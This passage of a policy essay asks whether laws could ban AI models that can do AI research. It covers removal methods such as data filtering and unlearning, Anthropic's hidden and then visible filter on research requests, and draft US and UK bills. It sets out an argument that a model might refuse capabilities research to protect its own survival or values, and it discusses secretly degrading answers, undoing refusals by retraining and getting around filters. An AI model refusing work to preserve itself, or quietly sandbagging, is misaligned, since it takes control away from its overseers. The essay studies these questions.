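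OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 working days of agent time for every day a person works. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but that share doesn't measure their ability to plan, since a good plan can be short and researchers may not ask for one.

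Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this partly on OpenAI's chart of how often agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reading as "AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process". OpenAI emphasises that success rates generally rose between January and July. Both readings are compatible with the data OpenAI describes. Naam's is more relevant to which side of a legal line models fall on now, and OpenAI's to how long they will stay there.

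### Whether a line could sit above today's models

These experiments used general-purpose models. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also answer questions and write business software for paying customers. A ban on models that can do AI engineering would therefore cover products already in wide use, much as critics of a capability ban say.

For now, a law could plausibly set a higher threshold, banning only models that can choose a worthwhile research question, pursue it for months and recognise when the approach has failed. Evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol would remain legal. Claude as Anthropic uses it would also remain legal, because people still choose the research direction. Companies' own safety thresholds for automated research are often similarly high.

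Like Khanna's ban, however, such a line might permit most of the speed-up that people fear. Anthropic argues that research would go on accelerating even if Claude never developed good judgement, because each person could direct far more work. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. If people must still do a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and models do the rest *s* times as fast, then:

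overall speed = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

| Share of work left to people | Overall speed if models do the rest 10 times as fast | Upper limit, however fast the models are |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic estimates that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would make the bottom row the closest match. The real speedup would be smaller, because experiments also need chips and many take a long time to run. But even in the top row, progress would be three times as fast as before, with every company complying with the law.

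In a related criticism, METR said Anthropic's earlier report overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 may be an early example. According to Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR relied on a private Anthropic measure of ability, so outsiders can't easily check this estimate.

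### The case that the gap will last

Companies improve models fastest on tasks with answers they can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can produce many mathematics problems, a program can discard the wrong answers, and the correct ones become training data. Research judgement is harder to teach this way, because it may take months to find out whether a decision was good, and other decisions will have affected the outcome by then. The article suggests that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn as much from a few examples as people do.

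People also make mistakes when they grade research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that both people and AI agents may miss systematic errors in the results. A company that trained a model on such grades might teach it to produce convincing work instead of correct work. The argument applies less to research that makes models more capable, because a company can usually measure whether the new model scores higher, while a mistake in alignment may not show up until a model is in use.

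More agents may not make up for poor judgement either. Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents at once solves more problems in less time but quickly stops helping on the hardest ones, though he concedes that there are few experiments to go on. Chen and colleagues' agents could search widely because each attempt took only half an hour. Their paper warns that some alignment failures may appear only over days of work, which would make each attempt take far longer.

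One of Anthropic's scenarios is a lasting gap. It says more computing and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. That judgement might require a new idea on the scale of the transformer, though Anthropic doesn't think this is likely.

### The case that it will close soon

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that models have taken on longer tasks every year, with their time horizon growing from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours. If so, models could do a large part of research by completing many short tasks, with only occasional decisions about direction. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the individual tasks and still chose the wrong ones, which is evidence against the stronger claim that the ability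 to do short tasks is enough to complete a whole project.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics, according to Noahpinion. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026, Patel says, a model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks both fields have many results within reach of anyone persistent enough to try everything. The comparison works well for experiments that are cheap to run and easy to score, but it is weaker for large training runs, since nobody can try everything when each attempt takes weeks.

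Kirgis and colleagues identify a way AI's judgement might improve quickly. AI reviewers recognised many of the faults in the agents' papers, even though the agents couldn't fix them. If AI can tell good research from bad, companies could train models to produce work that AI reviewers rate highly. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the same reviewers on a mix of good and bad papers would be an easy way to check whether they can tell the difference.

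Demand from ordinary customers may do more than AI researchers to close the gap between coding ability and research ability. The agents abandoned ideas too early, forgot instructions, misused their budgets and stuck with plans that weren't working. AI companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults, because a business that wants a model to run a three-week software project would complain about all of them. Once they are fixed, commercially useful models will have much of the judgement that the law was meant to forbid, and a ban with a high threshold will start to cover them too.

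### How long a high line might hold

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow development down. If forecasts like these are right, a line drawn in late 2026 would stay above the best general models for about one to two years. Naam's arguments suggest a longer period, although he gives no date and says he could be wrong.

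Even if the sceptics are right to doubt an intelligence explosion, the legal line may not last much longer. Naam mainly argues that improving AI keeps getting harder, so even fully automated research might not lead to runaway progress. But a model could have enough judgement to cross the legal line and still produce only steady progress. How long the line lasts depends on when models acquire research judgement, and the evidence on that consists of two rejected papers and a test in which Claude was both the grader and the model being graded.

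Some kinds of judgement would probably stay specialised for longer. An accountant or a software firm has little use for knowing which training methods hold up in very large runs, and a model would have to learn this from records of expensive experiments, most of which belong to a few AI companies. A law could more plausibly draw a lasting line at that knowledge than at the ability to manage a long project, provided it also covers models those companies use only internally.

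## Whether research ability can be removed or blocked while the rest stays useful

A company that wants to sell a general model but not its AI research ability can try to build the model without that ability, or leave the ability in and stop customers from using it. Premise (2) is that building the model without it would spoil the model's general ability. The best evidence on removal comes from other subjects, mostly biology. Blocking has gone further in practice, and Anthropic has restricted some requests for help with AI research since June 2026. However, a blocked model still has the ability, so a capability ban would cover it.

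### Three ways to remove an ability

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of text, the training program slightly changes the model's parameters to reduce its prediction error, called the loss. To judge whether they have removed a subject from a model, researchers measure the loss on that subject, which should rise, and on everything else, which should stay low.

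The most direct method is to leave the material out of the training data. The developer defines the unwanted subject, uses a program to find and remove every document about it, and trains a new model on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, resistant to tampering. This is plausible because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model from scratch.

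Deciding how much training data to discard is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for biology. The weak filter removes only articles classified as biology, so the model can still pick up some biology from articles about medicine. The strict filter also removes articles about medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment, which include a lot that customers want.

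Another method confines knowledge of an unwanted subject to one part of the network, which the developer reserves before training and deletes afterward. During training, text about that subject may change only the reserved parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers picked 20 terms related to virology, such as "virus", "herpes" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into a small part of eight layers.

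They then retrained the model on virology to see how much would return. Afterward, its loss was still 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts related to weapons, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational text. If they measured loss in the usual units, the probability the model typically gave to the correct next word fell by about 17% on the biology texts and 3% on the general ones. The removal was therefore selective and partly survived retraining. But a model with a 17% drop may still retain a good deal of virology, and a company competing for customers would notice a 3% drop on everything else.

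*Beyond Data Filtering* tests an improved version of this method. For any given loss on other subjects, the improved method removed more biology knowledge than either filter did. The advantage seems to come from how it handles labelling mistakes, and a developer who has to label billions of documents will make many of them. When a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns from it. With the improved method, unlabelled biology articles still changed mainly the reserved parameters.

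The third method, unlearning, starts with a finished model, so it avoids the cost of training a new one. The developer trains the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while continuing to train it on others. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a little further training can reverse current unlearning methods. The paper also tested an ideal case, in which the model learned to imitate another model that had never seen the unwanted material. Even then, the knowledge was easy to restore, because the training had changed the model's behaviour without removing the knowledge from its parameters.

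Lee and colleagues' remedy is distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. A new model that starts from random parameters and copies an unlearned model picks up its remaining behaviour without the abilities that unlearning suppressed. To avoid training from scratch, they add random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. This made the removal more durable on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Companies often distil their models anyway, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand.

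### Facts and shared skills

None of these experiments tried to remove AI research ability, which is harder to remove than knowledge of biology. The word "herpes" rarely appears in texts about other subjects. An equivalent list for AI research would include "training", "batch", "loss" and "layer", which also appear in many unrelated texts. Better labels could solve that problem, but it would still be hard to remove a skill that a model can learn from many other subjects.

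A model that has never read a particular fact about a virus usually can't work it out by reasoning, because somebody had to discover it in a laboratory. But a model learns how to diagnose a stalled program from examples in payroll systems, games and web browsers as well as AI training code. If a developer deletes the AI examples, the model can still apply what it learned from the others.

Running experiments and interpreting results are much the same, since medical researchers and marketing analysts also have to tell a real effect from noise. Choosing research directions depends more on specialised facts about large training runs, so removal is probably most useful there.

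A commenter on *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of two Anthropic releases, speculates that Anthropic trained the models on its internal documents, so they might reveal trade secrets. If so, Anthropic could leave its experiment records out of the training data for the models it sells without making them worse at spreadsheet work. This would do less to hold back other frontier companies, which could give the model their own records.

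Writing kernels is a good example of a shared skill. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and faster kernels make an AI model cheaper to run. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote kernels for seven open-source models that biologists use to study genes and proteins. With these and other changes, the biology models ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast and gave identical results. The company says this work would normally take a team of performance engineers weeks, and that the speedup cut the estimated cost of large analyses by 30% to 60%.

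AI companies need the same kernel-writing skill to make their language models faster, so it is a valuable part of AI engineering. A developer could not remove it from a model without also taking it away from biologists. This supports premise (2) for kernel writing, but other parts of AI research may be easier to separate from other useful abilities.

A developer could try the equivalent of the strict biology filter and discard statistics, numerical computing and chip programming along with AI papers. The model would probably become worse at AI research, but it would also become worse at the work many customers pay for, as premise (2) predicts. Scher's proposed 5% limit on code in the training data would have a similar effect.

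### An experiment that would settle it

A first experiment could compare a model trained on everything with one trained on the same data minus anything about AI research. But the filtered model would also have less training data, and might do worse for that reason alone. A better experiment would be to train four models of the same size.

| Model | What the developer leaves out | What the comparison would show |
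|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | How well the model does with all the data |
| Control | Random text, as much as the narrow filter removes | The effect of having less to read |
| Narrow filter | AI papers, training code and records of AI experiments | The effect of losing specialised knowledge |
| Wide filter | The same, plus statistics, numerical computing and chip programming | The effect of losing related skills |

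Each model would then do several AI research tasks, such as speeding up training code, improving a smaller model and planning a study of an open question. It would also do similar ordinary tasks, such as speeding up a video encoder, improving a sales forecast and planning a customer survey. If the narrow filter greatly reduced performance on AI research but left performance on the ordinary tasks at the control's level, premise (2) would be false for models of that size. If only the wide filter reduced research ability, and performance on the ordinary tasks fell about as much, the premise would look right.

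The researchers should repeat the tests after giving the filtered models a machine-learning textbook and a few recent papers. If a filtered model then catches up with unfiltered ones, the filtering removed some knowledge but not the ability that a ban is meant to prevent. The researchers should also measure how much retraining it takes to restore the ability, which would matter most under a law that covers models somebody could modify.

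The main difficulty is model size. A model with 0.7 billion parameters can't do AI research, so trying to remove that ability would make no measurable difference. The experiment needs models strong enough for the full version to do AI research well, and very few organisations can afford to train four of them.

Distillation might provide a cheaper test. Researchers could train a new model to copy a frontier model's answers on ordinary work, leaving out every answer about AI, and then test it on AI research. If it did nearly as well as the original, it must have learned the skill from ordinary work. A poor result would be harder to interpret because copies are often worse at everything. The researchers would have to compare the drop in research ability with the drop on other tasks also left out of the training.

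### Models that decline

A developer can also leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse requests for AI research. Some people who fear recursive self-improvement think all models should refuse capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more capable. One argument is that a model that helps build its successor is building its replacement rather than improving itself, because the company will discard it when the successor is ready. If the model cares about its own survival or values, it has a reason to refuse.

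One reply is that this reason may disappear just when refusal matters most. A model as good as the best human researchers might find ways to improve itself without changing its values, for example by choosing its own training material or editing its own program. It could then refuse to build a replacement and still become much more powerful.

Another reply is that refusals by present models wouldn't help much, because these models can't do capabilities research by themselves and a refusal only deprives people of an assistant. This is a good reply if only some companies' models refuse, but a weaker one if they all do, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that assistance alone already speeds up research a good deal.

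Refusal training also does little to restrict the company that does it. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the usual safeguards, and testers use them to measure dangerous abilities. A company that wanted to automate its research could make such a version too. Someone who obtained a model's parameters could probably train it to stop refusing, since Lee and colleagues found that changing a model's outputs doesn't reliably remove the ability behind them.

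A model that refused too broadly would also hold back safety work. The misbehaviour tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, include one for whether the models refuse to help with AI safety research. Some work, such as cleaning training data, makes models both safer and more capable, and it isn't obvious whether a model trained to decline capabilities research should help with it.

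### A filter on requests for AI research

Anthropic does much of the blocking on Fable 5 with separate programs it calls classifiers. They check what users ask for and stop Fable from answering if they detect, for example, an attempt to develop a cyberattack. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

The filter for AI research originally worked in secret. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. According to the wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose safety measures might be weaker. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing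 models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

Many AI researchers objected. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with AI (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball said the policy made it more believable that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that the measure seemed to be much more about protecting Anthropic's competitive position than about safety.

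Anthropic apologised within two days and switched to visible blocking. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that it had chosen a hidden filter partly because it could make one narrower. When refusals are visible, people trying to get around the filter can see whether each attempt has worked. The company therefore has to block a wider range of requests to keep the filter effective, which also blocks more harmless ones.

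*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that visible blocking is better than hidden blocking, even if it affects ten times as many requests, because users who know about a hidden filter may suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd. That includes the large majority of users, whose requests never trigger the filter. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) also objects that if hidden filters are harder to defeat, Anthropic had more reason to use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it chose visible ones.

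The filter restricts research at a much lower level of ability than Anthropic's own danger threshold. The company judged that Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5, wasn't close to replacing its researchers and engineers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes some tension between that judgement and the decision to keep rivals from using the model. But Anthropic expected the hidden version of the filter to affect about 0.03% of traffic, whereas a capability ban with the same low threshold would have taken the whole model off the market.

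### Telling AI research from ordinary programming

AI research ability is difficult to remove from a model because it overlaps with other skills, and the overlap also makes it difficult to recognise which requests to block. Suppose a program running on several computers stops because one is waiting for a message that another never sent. The programmer pastes 40 lines of code into Fable and asks what is wrong. She could be training a language model, forecasting the weather or pricing insurance, and the repair might be the same in all three cases.

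The filter can use other clues. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A file that describes a training run on thousands of AI chips would be good evidence. But a request with no such context gives the filter little evidence, and a large project consists mostly of small requests that look ordinary.

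Anthropic blocks only a narrow set of tasks, such as building the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. Few people outside AI companies do this work. The kernels that Mythos 5.1 wrote for biologists took much the same skill as the blocked kind, but they were tested on an Nvidia H100, a widely used chip.

This still allows most ordinary programming, but it also allows much of AI research. Anthropic's examples don't cover working out whether a result is noise, or testing a new training method on a small model. A company could develop the method with Fable's help and have its own engineers scale it up.

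A wider filter would catch more of this research but also make many more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests contribute to frontier development and the filter catches 90 of them. The table shows what happens as it wrongly flags a larger share of the other requests.

| Other requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per million requests | Correct flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
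|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |

Even a filter that is right about 99.9% of harmless requests would be wrong about most of the requests it flagged. The mistakes would fall mainly on people whose work resembles frontier development, so accountants, for example, would seldom notice them. Anthropic expected the 0.03% of affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, each with an average amount of traffic, the filter would affect about 30% of their requests. The share would be higher if there were fewer organisations, and lower if they sent more traffic than average, as they probably do. It would probably still be far above 0.03%.

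A few users have described apparent mistakes. One told Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, that the filter had flagged a question about why few people had followed up an obscure 2012 machine-learning paper. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, but found the quality of the work high.

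Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter. It also says that the volume of such mistakes was low in September 2026, and Anthropic now charges customers for requests that it refuses. But the rate of mistakes could still be high among the few customers who work on language models, and outsiders would need that rate to judge how well the filter separates permitted from forbidden research.

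The restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to study AI research ability, as Kirgis and colleagues found. Safety researchers have a similar problem, because some of their work involves training language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that while the filter was hidden, its author and many friends in the field couldn't tell whether it would affect their research, and hesitated to use Fable.

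Filters can become more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The improvement was largely on health questions and basic biology, and research in the life sciences still went to a weaker model. A filter for AI research could similarly learn to let through a student's homework on neural networks. It would still have trouble distinguishing between two engineers who ask for the same code, one for a hospital and the other for a frontier company.

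### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic handles biology by vetting users. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the two models have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5.1 allows more work in the life sciences, and will allow more in cybersecurity once Anthropic extends an existing access programme to it. All the other safeguards still apply to approved life scientists, which suggests that the filter on AI research does too. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said that Mythos 5 didn't include Fable's classifiers.

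Comparing such pairs shows how much ability a filter takes away. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus was in effect doing the work. Where the filters weren't triggered, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic had therefore blocked most of the new model's advantage in cybersecurity and kept it in other fields, without removing anything from the model.

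Ordinary coding may still have suffered a little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, because a weaker model took over some tasks. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the filter on AI research may not have contributed to it. Fable 5.1 still outscored Claude Opus 5 (52.3%), an earlier model whose cybersecurity filter triggers less often.

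Sending blocked requests to an older model is a weak restriction on AI research. When Fable 5 came out, those requests went to Opus 4.8, which did very well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A blocked user loses only the latest improvement, and the next fallback model will probably be better than Opus 4.8.

A capability ban would treat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model, but a use restriction could distinguish them. The filter works only while Anthropic runs the model on computers it or its partners control. Someone who stole the parameters would get the model without the filter, and a company that publishes its parameters can't make users keep a filter on. Developers of open-weight models would have to remove the ability itself, using methods that these experiments did not test on AI research.

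Lambert wants Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the AI research restrictions, similar to the access it gives approved biologists. Vetting AI researchers would be harder to justify to those it excludes than vetting biologists. A biologist at a large drug company is a natural candidate for the life sciences programme, but an engineer at a large AI company may be turned away because she is well placed to use the model for frontier research.

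## What draft laws and company thresholds would catch

A ban would have to define a research-capable model, and critics predict that any such definition will also cover ordinary useful models. By late 2026, this prediction could be tested against draft laws and against the thresholds for AI research ability in AI companies' safety policies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK.

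Four systems can serve as test cases. The first is a small coding model, with 7 billion parameters, that completes lines of code as a programmer types. Claude Fable 5.1 represents general models that anyone can buy. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, represents the strongest models, which companies offer only to approved users. AlphaFold represents narrow scientific models.

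### Superintelligence in the American bill

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their early summary covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

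The second description is much narrower. Fable 5.1 translates, summarises, answers questions and writes software, so it arguably matches people on a broad range of tasks. To exceed people across most domains, it would have to outperform them at most mental work. The release also leaves out systems that someone could modify. Under the early wording, Fable 5.1 would count as superintelligent if Mythos 5.1 did, because Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing the safeguards.

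Neither description specifies which humans a system has to match or exceed. A general model may draft a better contract than the average adult but a worse one than a good contract lawyer. The ban could cover products already on sale if the comparison is with the average adult, but it may not cover anything yet if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field.

Both versions also ban any AI able to disempower humanity, but accounts describe that ability differently. The Los Angeles Times describes a system able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment, while Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes one capable of planning it. A chatbot might write a plausible plan for a coup without being able to carry it out, so a law that requires both planning and execution would cover far fewer systems.

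### "AI building AI"

Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI", according to Scripps News, which the press release describes as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This part of the bill comes closest to banning research-capable models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these are the ability to deceive people, the ability to modify the system's own functions, and the ability to "uplift" work on designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

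A model that designs and trains a separate, stronger successor hasn't modified its own functions, so a literal reading would miss the case Casar seems most worried about. The same reading would arguably cover an office assistant that saves new instructions for itself after a user corrects it.

The phrase "instead of humans" is closer to the concern, but doesn't specify how much of the work AI has to take over. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but as of August 2026 it did none of the company's research fully autonomously. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Claude would remain legal for now under that description, as it would under Khanna's proposed treaty.

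The rule on deception has a similar problem. Anyone can ask a chatbot to play a con man, and Chen and colleagues had to train even small models to lie less, so a ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every language model. Scripps News, however, describes a ban on models that "try to" escape oversight or deceive people. Developers can hope to reduce that tendency by training, but a model that understands people well enough to advise them will probably always be able to mislead them.

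Casar has promised that the bill won't affect most users. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said, and Roll Call reports him saying that the bill would not pause all AI. His promise is consistent with the pause, which would stop companies from developing new advanced models but needn't remove old ones from sale. It is harder to reconcile with the bans, because the superintelligence ban covers deployment as well as development. If a court found that an existing product met the bill's definition of superintelligence, the company would have to withdraw it.

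The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This assumes that developers can remove the ability to hack and still have a useful model, which Zvi denies.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their federal charters and have to hand over their technology for destruction. With penalties this severe, a company that isn't sure where the legal limit is will probably stay well below it, so a vague ban may stop more development than its sponsors intend.

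### The compute line

The pause is easier to apply. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions of the bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would apply it to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The sponsors' summaries give no number, so the figure rests on his account.

Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a simple rule:

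operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

If the small coding model is trained on 2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), its training takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the limit. AlphaFold is also far below the limit. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are almost certainly above it, since OpenAI reached that scale with GPT-4, released in March 2023.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, and at that rate the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. The threshold therefore covers a large part of the general-purpose market, including models that nobody now considers frontier.

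DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B and some other capable models fall below the American limit, so a company could train another model of similar scale during the pause. It could also take DeepSeek-V3 and train it further with twice the computing used originally, for a total of about 9 × 10^24 operations. As under MIRI's treaty, better algorithms would gradually let developers do more within the limit.

The American limit, like MIRI's, applies regardless of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but it only imposes extra duties on their developers. A poorly placed threshold does more harm when it stops development than when it requires a company to run more tests.

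### The British bill and its precursors

Miotti's group, ControlAI, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The draft is still worth reading because it handles AI research more carefully than the American bill seems to, though the text Sobel introduced may differ.

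ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because this definition depends on the harm a system could do, a model could be better than any person at chemistry and law and still be legal.

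The draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. Computing power is a precursor resource. The draft sets no limit on the amount, but the largest suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much and for what. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, and the draft names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names only one, automated AI research and development, and pursuing it would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

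The draft therefore leaves AI research off its list of restricted skills. It restricts AI research mainly as an activity, so nobody needs to measure how good a model is at it. The offence is to pursue the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

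Suppose a model writes a plan for 200 experiments and an engineer approves it. Overnight, the model runs the experiments, picks the best result, changes the training method and starts a second round without her approval. The first round is lawful because she approved it, but the second probably isn't if a court regards it as a new stage. A third round would be lawful if she approved its plan before it started.

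The draft doesn't require the person approving an AI's research to understand what they approve, even though for the four precursor skills it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". A hacking system would count as independent even if somebody clicked "yes" at every step, but the same click might be enough to make AI research lawful. A court could decide that approval has to be genuine, and drafters could easily apply the stricter test to AI research too. They also need to correct the definition of material autonomy, which refers to itself instead of to the definition of automated research.

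The offence could also apply before a model is capable of anything dangerous, because it depends on what the developer is trying to build. OpenAI could break the law well before it succeeded in building an automated AI researcher, if it did a substantial part of the work in the UK and intended the system to choose its own methods without approval at each stage.

The rule may also cover harmless work. The draft defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify, which could include a spam filter. Many scientists use automatic tuning programs that try different designs for a model and keep the best one. A program that tunes a model for reading X-rays is designing and testing an AI system, and may choose the design without human approval. The scientist could reasonably reply that she approved the whole search when she started it, but she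 might have to argue this in a criminal court.

#### Ordinary skills that feed dangerous ones

The draft's rules on precursor skills address entanglement in more detail. Ministers would have to set precautions for developers, including filtering training data and not rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour. The precautions would also have to cover abilities that are not dangerous in themselves but are likely to produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill through shared techniques, knowledge or underlying competencies.

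Coding is an obvious example, since a model that is better at finding bugs in a payment system will usually be better at finding ways to break into one. The draft would therefore require ministers to consider ordinary coding ability. If they applied the rule strictly, the bill might restrict general models more because of their hacking ability than because of their AI research ability. Ministers could also add AI research to the list of precursor skills later, with Parliament's approval.

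The draft would require ministers to explain why each precaution is needed, give evidence that it restricts no more than the danger requires, and review the assessment at least every six months. The burden on a developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk. These limits would probably protect a student with a small model, but they would do less for a company building next year's general model, which will presumably be better at coding than this year's.

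### What the companies' thresholds ask

AI companies have set their own thresholds for dangerous AI research ability. Each company decides whether its model has crossed one, and if it has, the company usually has to improve its security or other safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By June 2026 the company was asking instead whether a model was close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model reached the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research, and OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

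Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had two thresholds. A model crossed the first if people had used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The first depends on how much progress speeds up, regardless of who does the work. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which would arguably meet the first threshold even though people were still in charge.

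These thresholds mention AI research ability directly, which neither bill's definition of superintelligence does. But they are written for companies that can watch their own researchers at work, and a government inspector couldn't easily tell whether a model was as useful as a mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. The companies can also revise their own policies when a threshold becomes inconvenient, whereas a legislature would have to amend the law.

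### The same four systems under every definition

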